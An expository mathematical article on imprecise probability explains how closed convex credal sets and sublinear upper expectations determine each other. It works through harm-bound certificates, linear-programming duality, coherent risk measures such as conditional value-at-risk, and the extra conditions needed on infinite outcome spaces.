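# Convex sets of probability distributions and sublinear upper expectations

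## What are the two ways to state a worst-case expected-harm bound?

Probability theory usually describes an uncertain situation with a single probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Evidence often does not settle which distribution is right, so statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers may work with a set of distributions, any of which may be right, and draw only the conclusions that hold for all of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set, and the field that studies these sets is called imprecise probability.

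An urn from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, used as an illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), shows why sets of probability distributions are needed. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, and nothing about the urn favours one number in that range over another.

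A credal set can also be described by its upper expectation, which takes any numerical quantity, such as a cost or a harm, and returns its largest expected value over the set. The upper expectation is a functional, meaning a function whose inputs are themselves functions. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, notes a one-to-one match between closed convex sets of distributions and functionals of the corresponding "lower" kind. The match appears in program verification, the study of sequential decisions with random results, games, and Shige Peng's probability theory for uncertain models. The same practical question arises in all of them: when can someone verify a bound on worst-case expected harm using the functional, without handling the set?

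### Distributions, mixtures and extreme points

Take a finite list of outcomes. A distribution p gives each outcome ω a probability p(ω) of at least 0, and the probabilities add up to 1. A random variable f attaches a real number f(ω) to each outcome. Its expected value under p is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

E_p(f) = sum over all ω of p(ω) × f(ω).

When the numbers measure harm, the random variable is a harm function.

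A mixture of two distributions p and q is t·p + (1 − t)·q, with t between 0 and 1. It gives the overall chances when a biased coin decides whether p or q governs the outcome. A set of distributions is convex when it contains every mixture of its members. The convex hull of a set consists of all mixtures of finitely many members, and it is the smallest convex set that contains the original. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members, such as a corner of a triangle. A closed set includes its own boundary. Hermann Minkowski proved that a closed and bounded convex set in finitely many dimensions is the convex hull of its extreme points (Flåm and Greco, *Tracing the Modern Concept of Convexity*). Distributions on a finite list of outcomes always form a bounded set, so any closed convex set of them is fully described by its extreme points.

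"Credal set" commonly means a closed convex set of probability distributions, as in Škulj's *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025), but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses the term for any set of distributions.

### Upper and lower expectations

For a credal set C and a random variable f, the upper and lower expectations are

U(f) = the maximum of E_p(f) over all p in C,

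L(f) = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in C.

If C has only one member, both reduce to the ordinary expected value. The maximum always occurs at an extreme point, though it may occur at other members too, because the expected value under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their expected values and cannot exceed the larger one.

The two functionals are conjugate, which means that either one determines the other:

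L(f) = −U(−f).

Conjugacy holds because replacing f by −f reverses the sign of every expected value, so the member of C that gives −f its largest expected value gives f its smallest. The indicator of an event equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the event's probability. Its upper and lower expectations are the event's upper and lower probabilities, and conjugacy becomes the rule that the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it does not occur.

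Upper expectations obey four rules. If f is nowhere larger than g, then U(f) ≤ U(g). The upper expectation of a constant is that constant. Multiplying f by a non-negative number multiplies U(f) by the same number. The fourth rule is U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g), where the two sides can differ because different members of C may maximize the expectations of f and g. *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (Peng, 2010) defines a sublinear expectation by these four rules. Lower expectations satisfy the last rule with the inequality reversed, which makes them superlinear.

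### A system with three outcomes

Suppose a run of some system has one of three outcomes, and a harm function h assigns 0 to safe, 1 to minor, and 10 to severe. The evidence supports only three limits: P(minor) is between 0.1 and 0.3, P(severe) is at most 0.05, and P(minor or severe) is at most 0.32.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the pair P(minor), P(severe) fixes the whole distribution. The permitted pairs fill a five-sided region of the plane, whose corners are the extreme points of the credal set:

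| P(safe) | P(minor) | P(severe) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

So U(h) = 0.77 and L(h) = 0.1. In the worst case, severe outcomes have their maximum probability of 0.05, and the joint limit of 0.32 leaves 0.27 for minor ones. The expected values of −h at the corners are −0.10, −0.30, −0.50, −0.77 and −0.60. The largest is −0.10, and changing its sign gives L(h), as conjugacy requires.

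Geometrically, all pairs with expected harm c lie on the line P(minor) + 10·P(severe) = c. As c increases, this line moves across the region, and 0.77 is the largest c for which it intersects the region.

### One bound, two statements

An engineer who wants to guarantee that expected harm is at most c can state the guarantee about the set:

for every p in C, E_p(h) ≤ c.

The engineer can also state it about the functional:

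U(h) ≤ c.

When U is defined from C as above, the two statements are equivalent because the largest number in a collection is at most c exactly when every number in it is. In the example, both hold for c = 0.8 and both fail for c = 0.75, because expected harm under the fourth distribution in the table exceeds 0.75. By conjugacy, both are also equivalent to L(−h) ≥ −c, a lower bound on expected reward when reward is the negative of harm. Work on reward-seeking agents tends to use this version. For example, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses lower expectations for planning.

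The equivalence is less trivial when U is given without a credal set, for example as the output of a program analyser or as a formula for financial risk. The inequality U(h) ≤ c then limits expected harm over a credal set only if U is the upper expectation of such a set. A theorem identifies which functionals are upper expectations. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) notes that, in finite dimensions, this theorem follows from Minkowski's result that a hyperplane can separate two disjoint convex sets.

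### What a verifier gains from the functional

The statement about the set covers infinitely many distributions. Checking only the extreme points makes the task finite, but there can be very many of them. Suppose a system has twenty outcomes and we know only that none has a probability above 0.1. The credal set then has 184,756 extreme points, one for each way of giving ten outcomes probability 0.1 each. Yet the upper expectation of any harm function on this set is the average of its ten largest values, which we can find by sorting the values once. More generally, Škulj notes that linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear limits, evaluates lower expectations over a credal set efficiently.

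The rules for U also allow very short proofs. In the three-outcome example let a be the indicator of "minor or severe" and s the indicator of "severe". Then h = a + 9s, since a minor outcome scores 1 and a severe one scores 1 + 9. The evidence gives U(a) ≤ 0.32 and U(s) ≤ 0.05, and so

U(h) ≤ U(a) + 9·U(s) ≤ 0.32 + 0.45 = 0.77.

Anyone who accepts the two limits can check this line without using the region or its corners. Finding a good decomposition takes some care. For example, if m is the indicator of "minor", then h = m + 10s also holds, but it gives a bound of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. That bound is correct but slightly loose, because no member of the set has both P(minor) = 0.3 and P(severe) = 0.05.

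Walley calls the general version of this procedure natural extension. It starts from limits on the expectations of some random variables and searches all non-negative combinations of those limits for the tightest bound they imply on the expectation of another. Miranda reports in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that this bound equals the worst case over all distributions that meet the original limits, as long as at least one such distribution exists.

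### What can go wrong

The proviso about at least one distribution matters a good deal. Suppose a second team adds to the three limits the claim that P(safe) is at most 0.6. The probabilities could then total at most 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92, so no distribution meets all the limits and the credal set is empty. The statement that every member has expected harm at most c is now true for any c at all. The arithmetic on U breaks down in the same way. Let z be the indicator of "safe", so that z + a always equals 1. Harm never exceeds 10, and 10 = 125·(z + a) − 115, which yields

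U(h) ≤ 125 × 0.92 − 115 = 0.

Larger multiples yield negative bounds. Every step follows the rules, yet the result is a certificate that a system with severe failures is harmless. Miranda says that such bounds incur a sure loss, because a person who traded at the corresponding prices would lose money whatever happened. A verifier who works only with the functional must first rule out sure loss.

Another mistake is to record only the upper and lower probabilities of events and rebuild expectations from those. This is harmless for a single distribution, whose event probabilities fix all expected values, but Walley gives a small counterexample for credal sets. A football match can end in a win, a draw or a loss for the home team, and someone judges that not winning is at least as probable as winning, winning at least as probable as drawing, and drawing at least as probable as losing. The distributions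 that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw have probability 1/2 each. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each, and at the third, all three results are equally probable. The upper probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, and the lower ones are 1/3, 1/4 and 0. But the distributions that satisfy only these bounds form a larger set with five corners. One of the new corners gives a win probability 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6, which makes a draw more probable than a win. A quantity worth 1 for a draw, −1 for a win and 0 for a loss has upper expectation 0 over the triangle and 1/6 over the larger set. An upper bound of 0.1 on its expectation therefore holds for the triangle but not for the larger set, and the upper and lower event probabilities don't determine which set is meant. In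 the earlier three-outcome example, event probabilities do suffice, because all three limits there are limits on events. Peng gives the same loss of information as a reason for treating expectation, not probability, as the basic notion.

Both statements of the bound can fail if the set leaves out the true distribution. For example, if the true P(minor) is 0.2 and the true P(severe) is 0.1, expected harm is 1.2, which exceeds the bound of 0.77. The functional also can't distinguish a set from its convex hull, because it takes the same values for both. On infinite outcome spaces, it corresponds to a set of distributions only under extra conditions.

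### Where the two descriptions come from

The geometry of convex sets is older than its use in probability. Minkowski came to convex sets from number theory, while looking for the smallest value that a positive quadratic form, such as ax² + 2bxy + cy², takes at whole numbers that are not all zero. *From measuring tool to geometrical object* (Kjeldsen, 2007) traces how the bodies that Minkowski used to measure distance in this problem became a subject of study. He first defined them formally in the last chapter of his *Geometrie der Zahlen* (1896), as "nowhere concave bodies", and in 1897 he published a paper on "convex bodies" for their own sake.

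Minkowski also introduced what is now called the support function of a convex body. For each vector u, it gives the largest inner product of u with a point of the body. Flåm and Greco explain that he showed how to recover the body from these values. On a finite list of outcomes, a random variable is a vector of numbers and an expected value is an inner product, so an upper expectation is the support function of a credal set.

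In probability, the starting point was betting. Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in an event with a fair price, at which the person would either buy or sell a bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* credits C.A.B. Smith with questioning, in 1961, whether the buying and selling prices must agree. P.M. Williams took up the idea in 1975, and Walley developed it into a full theory in a 1991 book. Walley calls an expectation functional a "prevision". The lower prevision of f is the highest price a person would pay for f, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. In Miranda's example, a game-show urn pays 10,000 euros for a green ball, 5,000 for a red one and nothing for a black one. A contestant who knows only that the urn has no black balls should be ready to pay up to 5,000 euros for a draw and to sell the unseen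 prize for anything above 10,000.

The term "upper expectation" comes from robust statistics, where Peng traces it to a 1981 book by Peter Huber. Peng also credits Huber with the first proof, for finite outcome sets, that every sublinear expectation is a maximum of ordinary expectations. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath independently rediscovered the theorem in 1999 while working on measures of financial risk.

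## Why do closed convex sets and sublinear functionals determine each other?

Suppose a functional U maps random variables on a finite list of outcomes to real numbers and obeys the same four rules as upper expectations: it is monotone, keeps constants unchanged, is subadditive (the rule for sums) and is positively homogeneous (the rule for non-negative multiples). Then exactly one closed convex set of distributions has U as its upper expectation.

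### Translation and continuity

Adding a constant c to a harm function adds c to its upper expectation. Subadditivity gives U(f + c) ≤ U(f) + c. The same inequality, applied to f + c and −c, gives U(f) ≤ U(f + c) − c, so U(f + c) = U(f) + c.

It follows that U is continuous. If f and g differ by at most d at every outcome, then f ≤ g + d, so U(f) ≤ U(g) + d. Exchanging f and g gives |U(f) − U(g)| ≤ d. So if an engineer's harm scores are each wrong by at most 0.1, the bound is also wrong by at most 0.1. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) lists a sharper inequality, |U(f) − U(g)| ≤ U(|f − g|), which accounts for how probable each error can be. In the three-outcome system above, the upper probability of a severe outcome is 0.05, so an error of 2 in the severe score alone moves the bound by at most 0.1.

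Miranda uses a shorter list of conditions. Stated for U, they are subadditivity, positive homogeneity and the bound that U(f) is at most the largest value of f. Monotonicity follows because, when f ≤ g, the difference f − g is at most 0, so U(f) ≤ U(g) + U(f − g) ≤ U(g). For a constant c, the bound gives U(c) ≤ c and U(−c) ≤ −c. Then 0 = U(0) ≤ U(c) + U(−c) ≤ U(c) − c, so U(c) ≥ c and therefore U(c) = c.

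### From a set to its functional and back

For any functional U, let M(U) be the set of all distributions p such that E_p(f) ≤ U(f) for every random variable f. Each of these inequalities holds on a closed half-space, so M(U) is closed and convex.

Take a non-empty set C of distributions, convex or not, and let U_C be its upper expectation (if C isn't closed, read "least upper bound" for "maximum"). M(U_C) contains C, and therefore also the smallest closed convex set K around C. To show that it contains nothing else, take a distribution q outside K. Let k be the point of K nearest to q, treating distributions as vectors, and define the random variable f(ω) = q(ω) − k(ω). No p in K can have E_p(f) > E_k(f), because a small step from k towards p would then stay in K and come closer to q. So E_k(f) is the largest expected value of f over K. But

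E_q(f) − E_k(f) = sum over all ω of (q(ω) − k(ω))² > 0,

which means that E_q(f) > U_C(f) and q is not in M(U_C). This is the separating hyperplane theorem: some random variable exposes every distribution outside the closed convex hull. In the three-outcome system, the distribution with P(minor) = 0.3 and P(severe) = 0.05 respects the limits on each outcome separately. The indicator of "minor or severe" exposes it, with an expected value of 0.35 against an upper expectation of 0.32.

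Miranda's game-show urn shows how much a functional can recover from a finite set. Besides the prize described earlier, the contestant can buy a prize worth 9,000 euros for a black ball, 5,000 for red and nothing for green, and will pay up to 5,000 euros for the original prize and 4,000 for the new one. The distributions consistent with these prices form a region with four corners. If the urn holds ten balls, only twelve compositions fit. These are not quite equivalent to the whole region, though Miranda treats them as if they were. They give green a probability of at most 1/2, but one corner of the region gives green 5/9 and black 4/9, which no ten-ball urn can match. The upper probability of green therefore differs between the two sets.

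### From a functional to a set

If a functional U satisfies the four axioms, then for any random variable f₀ there is a distribution p in M(U) with E_p(f₀) = U(f₀). The Hahn–Banach theorem, which Peng states for any subadditive and positively homogeneous function, gives such a p by extending a linear function ℓ one dimension at a time.

On multiples of f₀, set ℓ(t·f₀) = t·U(f₀). For t ≥ 0 this equals U(t·f₀). For negative t it is at most U(t·f₀), because 0 = U(0) ≤ U(t·f₀) + U(−t·f₀). Next, take a random variable g outside the space on which ℓ already has values, and choose a value v for ℓ(g). The extended function stays below U as long as

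ℓ(x) − U(x − g) ≤ v ≤ U(y + g) − ℓ(y)

for all x and y in the old space, since homogeneity reduces every other multiple of g to these two cases. A suitable v exists because

ℓ(x) + ℓ(y) = ℓ(x + y) ≤ U(x + y) ≤ U(x − g) + U(y + g),

so nothing on the left of the condition exceeds anything on the right. With n outcomes, at most n − 1 such steps define ℓ for every random variable.

It remains to show that ℓ is an expectation. Since the indicator 1_ω of an outcome ω is never negative, monotonicity gives ℓ(−1_ω) ≤ U(−1_ω) ≤ 0, so ℓ(1_ω) ≥ 0. The axiom on constants gives ℓ(1) ≤ 1 and ℓ(−1) ≤ −1, so ℓ(1) = 1. The values ℓ(1_ω) therefore form a distribution p, which belongs to M(U) and satisfies E_p(f₀) = U(f₀). Since f₀ was arbitrary, U is the upper expectation of M(U). M(U) is the only closed convex set with this upper expectation, by the separation argument.

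A separation argument can also replace the stepwise extension. *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) shifts f₀ by a constant so that U(f₀) = 1, then obtains the distribution by separating f₀ from the convex set of random variables with U below 1.

Dropping monotonicity allows negative "probabilities". For two equally likely outcomes with values x and y, the mean plus two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb for a cautious estimate, equals the larger of 1.5x − 0.5y and 1.5y − 0.5x. This rule satisfies the other three axioms. But it gives a score of 1 to a system with harm −2 on one outcome and 0 on the other, which never does any damage, and no credal set can produce that score.

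### A dictionary of operations

Since sets and functionals determine each other, an operation on closed convex sets C and D has a counterpart on U_C and U_D.

| Sets | Functionals |
|---|---|
| C is contained in D | U_C(f) ≤ U_D(f) for every f |
| Closed convex hull of C and D together | the larger of U_C(f) and U_D(f) |
| Mixture: all t·p + (1 − t)·q with p in C and q in D | t·U_C(f) + (1 − t)·U_D(f) |
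| Intersection of C and D | greatest lower bound, over all g, of U_C(g) + U_D(f − g) |

In the first row, a larger set clearly has a larger functional. The converse, that M(U_C) lies inside M(U_D) if U_C ≤ U_D everywhere, requires the theorem. An analyst may therefore replace a complicated credal set with a simpler one that contains it, and every bound on the simpler set will hold for the original.

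The mixture rule holds because p and q can vary independently. Kroupa (2009), in *Affinity and Continuity of Credal Set Operator*, shows that the correspondence preserves mixtures in both directions and uses this to split some credal sets into simple pieces. Suppose a sensor log shows that 90 per cent of runs are safe and 10 per cent are not, but does not record whether the unsafe runs are minor or severe. The credal set is then a mixture, with weight 0.9 on the distribution that makes "safe" certain and weight 0.1 on the set of all distributions over "minor" and "severe". With the earlier harm scores of 0, 1 and 10, the upper expectation is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

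Kroupa also proves that, when there are finitely many outcomes, a sequence of credal sets converges exactly when their functionals converge at each random variable. Polytopes with a particularly regular corner structure can therefore approximate any credal set as closely as desired, although the general proof does not show how to find them.

Intersection matters most in practice, because we incorporate each new piece of evidence by intersecting the old credal set with another one. The smaller of U_C and U_D is an upper bound on the upper expectation over the intersection, but it is usually too high and may not be subadditive. In the three-outcome system, let C contain the distributions with P(minor or severe) ≤ 0.32 and D those with P(severe) ≤ 0.05. The upper expectation of harm is 3.2 over C, since all of the 0.32 could be severe, and 1.45 over D, since everything else could be minor. Over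 the intersection it is 0.77.

The formula in the table computes this number by splitting harm into two parts and bounding each over a different set. Any split gives a valid upper bound, because a distribution p in both sets satisfies E_p(f) = E_p(g) + E_p(f − g) ≤ U_C(g) + U_D(f − g). The earlier decomposition h = a + 9s, where a is the indicator of "minor or severe" and s that of "severe", is one such split, with a bounded over C and 9s over D. The theorem shows that if the sets overlap, the greatest lower bound over all splits, W(f), is the exact value. W satisfies the four axioms and is at most U_C and U_D, so it is the upper expectation of a set that lies inside both C and D, and cannot exceed the upper expectation of their intersection. If C and D do not overlap, some splits give arbitrarily low bounds, so W is minus infinity.

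### Certificates from linear programming

Usually the evidence consists of a finite list of limits E_p(g₁) ≤ b₁, …, E_p(g_k) ≤ b_k, where a lower limit on E_p(g) is written as an upper limit on E_p(−g). The worst expected harm over the distributions that satisfy these limits can be found with a linear program that maximises the sum of p(ω)·h(ω) subject to the limits, with the p(ω) non-negative and adding up to 1.

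A certificate for h consists of a constant c₀ and non-negative multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k for which, at every outcome,

h ≤ c₀ + λ₁·g₁ + … + λ_k·g_k.

Taking expected values on both sides gives, for every permitted p,

E_p(h) ≤ c₀ + λ₁·b₁ + … + λ_k·b_k.

Finding the certificate with the lowest right-hand side is another linear program, the dual of the original one. The duality theorem of linear programming says that the two optimal values are equal whenever at least one distribution obeys the limits, and the correspondence gives a short proof. Let W(h) be the lowest bound that a certificate can give for h. The sum of two certificates is a certificate for the sum of their harm functions, multiplying a certificate by a positive number scales its bound, and a certificate for g also works for any smaller f. Because some distribution obeys the limits, W can't fall below the expected value under that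 distribution, so W satisfies all four axioms. Some p therefore has E_p(h) = W(h) and E_p(f) ≤ W(f) for every f. This p obeys the limits, because E_p(g_i) ≤ W(g_i) ≤ b_i, so the expected harm under a permitted distribution equals the best certified bound.

In the three-outcome system, h = a + 9s is a certificate with multipliers 1 and 9, and checking it takes one equation per outcome. The distribution with probabilities 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05 has expected harm equal to the certified bound of 0.77, which proves that no certificate can give a tighter bound. A reader can verify the certificate and the distribution without knowing how they were found, so an error in the optimisation software cannot produce a false bound that passes the check.

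The multipliers also show how much the bound changes when each limit changes. If new evidence raises the limit on P(severe) from 0.05 to 0.06, the same certificate gives 0.32 + 0.54 = 0.86 without a new search. The certificate stays valid for any revised limits, but it may no longer be exact. Here it is exact until the limit on P(severe) reaches 0.22. Beyond that, the requirement that P(minor) be at least 0.1 keeps the true value at 2.3, and the old certificate gives a higher number.

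Checking a certificate takes more work as the number of outcomes grows, because the inequality must hold at each one. For a system with billions of states, a certificate is useful only if some structure in h and the g_i makes it possible to prove the inequality without listing the states.

### Natural extension and acceptable gambles

Walley's natural extension is this lowest certified bound, expressed in buying prices. Suppose the game-show contestant, still willing to pay 5,000 and 4,000 euros for the two earlier prizes, now considers a prize that pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Miranda computes the highest price that the earlier ones justify as 2,800 euros. Subtracting one fifth of the gain from buying the earlier prize priced at 4,000 euros leaves 2,800 for green, 2,800 for red and 3,000 for black, which is never below 2,800. The set gives the same price, because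 the expected values of the new prize at the four corners of the region are 3,000, 2,800, about 2,889 and 3,000, and the smallest is 2,800.

Natural extension also tightens limits that are consistent but loose. Miranda's contestant says that he would not sell the prize with 9,000 for black for 6,000 euros or less. But his willingness to pay 5,000 for the original prize already commits him to selling the other for anything above 5,000, because that sale leaves him at least as well off as buying the original, whatever the colour. Walley calls limits coherent when none of them is loose in this way. A verifier can work with incoherent limits as long as some distribution obeys them all, but quoting a loose limit directly gives a weaker bound than the evidence supports.

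Walley's theory includes one more equivalent description, a set of gambles that a person would accept. In terms of harm, let A contain every random variable f with U(f) ≤ 0. A is a closed convex cone: sums and non-negative multiples of its members stay inside it. It contains every f that is nowhere positive, and it contains no f that is positive at every outcome. Translation invariance recovers the functional, since U(f) is the smallest c for which f − c belongs to A. Checking that U(h) ≤ 0.77 then means checking that h − 0.77 belongs to A, and the certificate does this by building it from members that the evidence supplies:

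h − 0.77 = (a − 0.32) + 9·(s − 0.05).

### The same theorem in statistics, economics and finance

Maass remarks in *Continuous Linear Representation of Coherent Lower Previsions* that researchers have repeatedly reinvented Walley's functionals under other names. One of these, Huber's upper expectation from robust statistics, is U itself. Walley's coherent lower prevision is the conjugate L, and Miranda's three conditions are the axioms above with signs reversed. On infinite spaces, the set that matches a coherent prevision may include expectations that are only finitely additive, but this does not happen on a finite list of outcomes.

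Gilboa and Schmeidler, in their 1989 work on maxmin expected utility, started from choices instead of prices. In their model, a person ranks acts, which assign a lottery over consequences to each state of the world. Most of their axioms are standard in decision theory. The exceptions are certainty independence, which requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking, and uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either.

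The person's ranking of acts defines a functional I on utility-valued random variables. Certainty independence makes I homogeneous and translation invariant. Uncertainty aversion makes it superadditive. This follows directly for acts of equal value, and for other acts after adding a constant to the worse act's utilities to make the values equal. I is therefore a lower expectation, and a separation argument produces the closed convex set C. The person prefers the act whose smallest expected utility over C is larger. C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. But C reflects the person's attitude to uncertainty as well as any evidence they have, and the axioms don't require it to contain the true distribution.

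In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four desirable properties of a risk measure and tests existing margin rules against them. If X is the gain on a position, its risk is ρ(X) = U(−X) (Pelessoni and Vicig, *Convex Imprecise Previsions*). Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, interpret this number as a capital requirement, the smallest amount of money that makes the position acceptable to a supervisor. Translation invariance then means that adding one euro of cash reduces the requirement by one euro. The set A of acceptable gambles becomes the supervisor's acceptance set.

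The set of distributions is also called the "core" or "structure" in some of the literature that Kroupa cites, and the "uncertainty set" in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015). Such sets are also used outside finance, in statistical testing. An e-variable is a non-negative random variable whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so a large observed value counts as evidence against the hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) observes that this condition is U(E) ≤ 1, where U is the coherent risk measure that the null hypothesis defines. A statistician who proposes an e-variable must therefore verify a bound on a worst-case expectation.

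### Conditional value-at-risk

Banks and regulators have long used value-at-risk, the smallest threshold that losses exceed with probability at most r, where r is a small number such as 0.05. Föllmer and Weber show that it is not subadditive, using two events that each have probability at most r but whose union has probability greater than r. For example, let r = 0.05, and suppose that two loans each lose 1 with probability 0.04 and never fail together. Each loan alone has value-at-risk 0, but the pair loses 1 with probability 0.08, so its value-at-risk is 1, more than the sum for the separate loans. By the theorem, value-at-risk is not the upper expectation of any credal set.

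Conditional value-at-risk repairs this by averaging harm over the worst fraction r of probability. Föllmer and Weber treat it as the basic example of a coherent risk measure, and it also goes by the names "average value-at-risk" and "expected shortfall". Its credal set contains every distribution q that gives no outcome more than 1/r times its probability under a reference distribution P:

q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/r for every ω.

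Although the definition starts from a single P, the result is a worst case over many distributions. Föllmer and Weber also give a formula for it that involves only P and one extra number z:

minimum over z of [ z + (1/r) × E_P(max(h − z, 0)) ].

Every z gives an upper bound on the expected harm under any permitted q. This is because h ≤ z + max(h − z, 0) at each outcome, and the expected value of max(h − z, 0) under q is at most 1/r times its expected value under P. In the certificate, z is the constant and max(h − z, 0) is the multiplier for each outcome.

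Let r = 0.1, and let the reference distribution give safe, minor and severe outcomes probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The worst tenth consists of the severe outcomes and an equal probability of minor ones, so its average harm is (0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 1)/0.1 = 5.5. The formula gives the same value at z = 1, where it equals 1 + 10 × 0.05 × 9 = 5.5, and larger values at z = 0 (7.5) and z = 2 (6). If a severe outcome scored 1,000 instead of 10, value-at-risk at the same level would still be 1, but conditional value-at-risk would rise to 500.5.

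The credal set with 184,756 corners from the previous section is another example. Each of its twenty outcomes has probability at most 0.1, twice the uniform probability of 0.05, so its upper expectation is conditional value-at-risk for a uniform P and r = 1/2. Any number z between the tenth and eleventh largest harm scores is enough to verify the exact worst-case expected harm without using the corners.

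Föllmer and Weber describe a sense in which this risk measure is the natural replacement for value-at-risk. If no single outcome has positive probability under P, it is the smallest convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below value-at-risk. Insurers use it in the Swiss Solvency Test.

### Without homogeneity: penalties instead of a set

Positive homogeneity is the hardest of the axioms to defend in finance. Under it, an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple of its size, although Pelessoni and Vicig note that someone who must sell a very large holding at once may get a lower price per unit. Föllmer and Weber therefore keep monotonicity and translation invariance but ask only for convexity, U(t·f + (1 − t)·g) ≤ t·U(f) + (1 − t)·U(g) for t between 0 and 1. On a finite list of outcomes, such a functional has the form

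U(f) = maximum over all p of [ E_p(f) − α(p) ],

where the penalty α(p) is a number, or infinity, that reflects how seriously to take p. If U(0) = 0, the smallest penalty is 0. Pelessoni and Vicig recommend this condition, because without it a convex functional can lead to a sure loss. Homogeneity would force every penalty to be 0 or infinite, and the distributions with penalty 0 would then form the credal set. For a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of p with respect to a reference distribution P, a standard measure of how far p departs from P, the functional is (1/γ) × log E_P(exp(γ·h)) for some γ > 0. A bound U(h) ≤ c now means that E_p(h) ≤ c + α(p) for every p, so the guarantee weakens gradually as p moves away from P, and does not stop at the edge of a set.

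The drawback is that bounds no longer add. With γ = 1 and the reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the entropic functional assigns about 7.01 to the harm function with scores 0, 1 and 10. Doubling the scores gives 17.00, which is more than double. So for a certificate such as h = a + 9s, adding a bound on U(a) to nine times a bound on U(s) need not bound U(h). Convexity still gives U(h) ≤ t·U(a/t) + (1 − t)·U(9s/(1 − t)) for any t strictly between 0 and 1, but the verifier must then bound the functional at the larger quantities a/t and 9s/(1 − t).

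## What extra conditions does the correspondence need on infinite spaces?

The last step of the proof for finitely many outcomes defined the probability of each outcome ω as ℓ(1_ω), where ℓ is a linear functional. With infinitely many outcomes, the Hahn–Banach theorem still gives a linear ℓ that lies below U and equals it at a chosen f₀. But the values ℓ(1_ω) may add up to less than 1, and then ℓ may not be the expected value under any ordinary distribution.

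### A functional with no distribution below it

Suppose a system is certain to fail, and outcome n = 1, 2, 3, … means that it fails at step n. For a bounded function f, let U(f) be the limit superior of f(1), f(2), …, which is the limit, as N grows, of the least upper bound of f over all steps after N. This U obeys all four rules for upper expectations, but it is 0 for the indicator of any single step. A distribution p with E_p(f) ≤ U(f) for all f would therefore have p(n) = 0 for every n. No such distribution exists, because its probabilities would add up to 0 instead of 1.

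Ordinary distributions are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of a sequence of non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability only has to obey this rule for finitely many events. Finitely additive probabilities below the limit superior do exist, and they are exactly those that give probability 0 to every finite set of steps. A verifier who trusted U could certify, for every deadline N, that the system has probability 0 of failing by step N, although it is certain to fail. No ordinary distribution satisfies all of these certificates.

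### All bounded functions

The extra condition needed depends on which functions U is defined on. Peng allows any linear space of random variables that contains the constants and the absolute value of each member, such as the bounded measurable functions or the bounded continuous functions.

If U is defined on all bounded functions, the four axioms are enough, provided that finitely additive probabilities are allowed. U is then the upper expectation of exactly one non-empty convex set of finitely additive probabilities that is compact in the weak* topology, the coarsest topology in which E_Q(f) depends continuously on Q for every bounded f. The proof follows the finite case, with Q(A) = ℓ(1_A) for each event A. Every bounded function can be approximated uniformly by functions with finitely many values, so continuity makes ℓ the expected value under Q. Because the set is compact, for each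 harm function some member of the set attains the worst case.

A bound U(h) ≤ c still holds for every member of the set, including any ordinary distributions. But the set may contain no ordinary distributions, as with the limit superior, or its merely finitely additive members may make the bound higher than the ordinary distributions require.

### Bounded continuous functions

Suppose the outcomes form a Polish space, which is a space with a countable dense subset and a complete metric, such as the real line or the space of continuous paths. Suppose also that U acts only on bounded continuous functions. The natural notion of convergence is then weak convergence, in which p_n approaches p when E_{p_n}(f) approaches E_p(f) for every bounded continuous f.

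On infinite spaces, the functional U must also be regular, or continuous from above, which means that U(f_n) tends to 0 whenever bounded continuous functions f_n decrease to 0 at every outcome. A functional that satisfies the four axioms is the upper expectation of a weakly compact convex set of countably additive distributions if and only if it is regular, and the set is then unique.

Peng (2010) gives the main step in *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT*. Each linear ℓ below U satisfies ℓ(f_n) ≤ U(f_n), so ℓ(f_n) also tends to 0. By the Daniell–Stone theorem, a positive linear functional with this property is integration against a unique countably additive measure. Compactness follows from a result in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* (Denis, Hu and Peng, 2008), which proves that the upper expectation of any set of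 distributions is regular exactly when every sequence in the set has a weakly convergent subsequence. Weak compactness implies regularity because the functions p ↦ E_p(f_n) are continuous and decrease to 0 on a weakly compact set. By Dini's theorem, this convergence is uniform, so U(f_n) → 0.

By Prohorov's theorem, the same condition holds exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set of outcomes whose complement has upper probability below ε.

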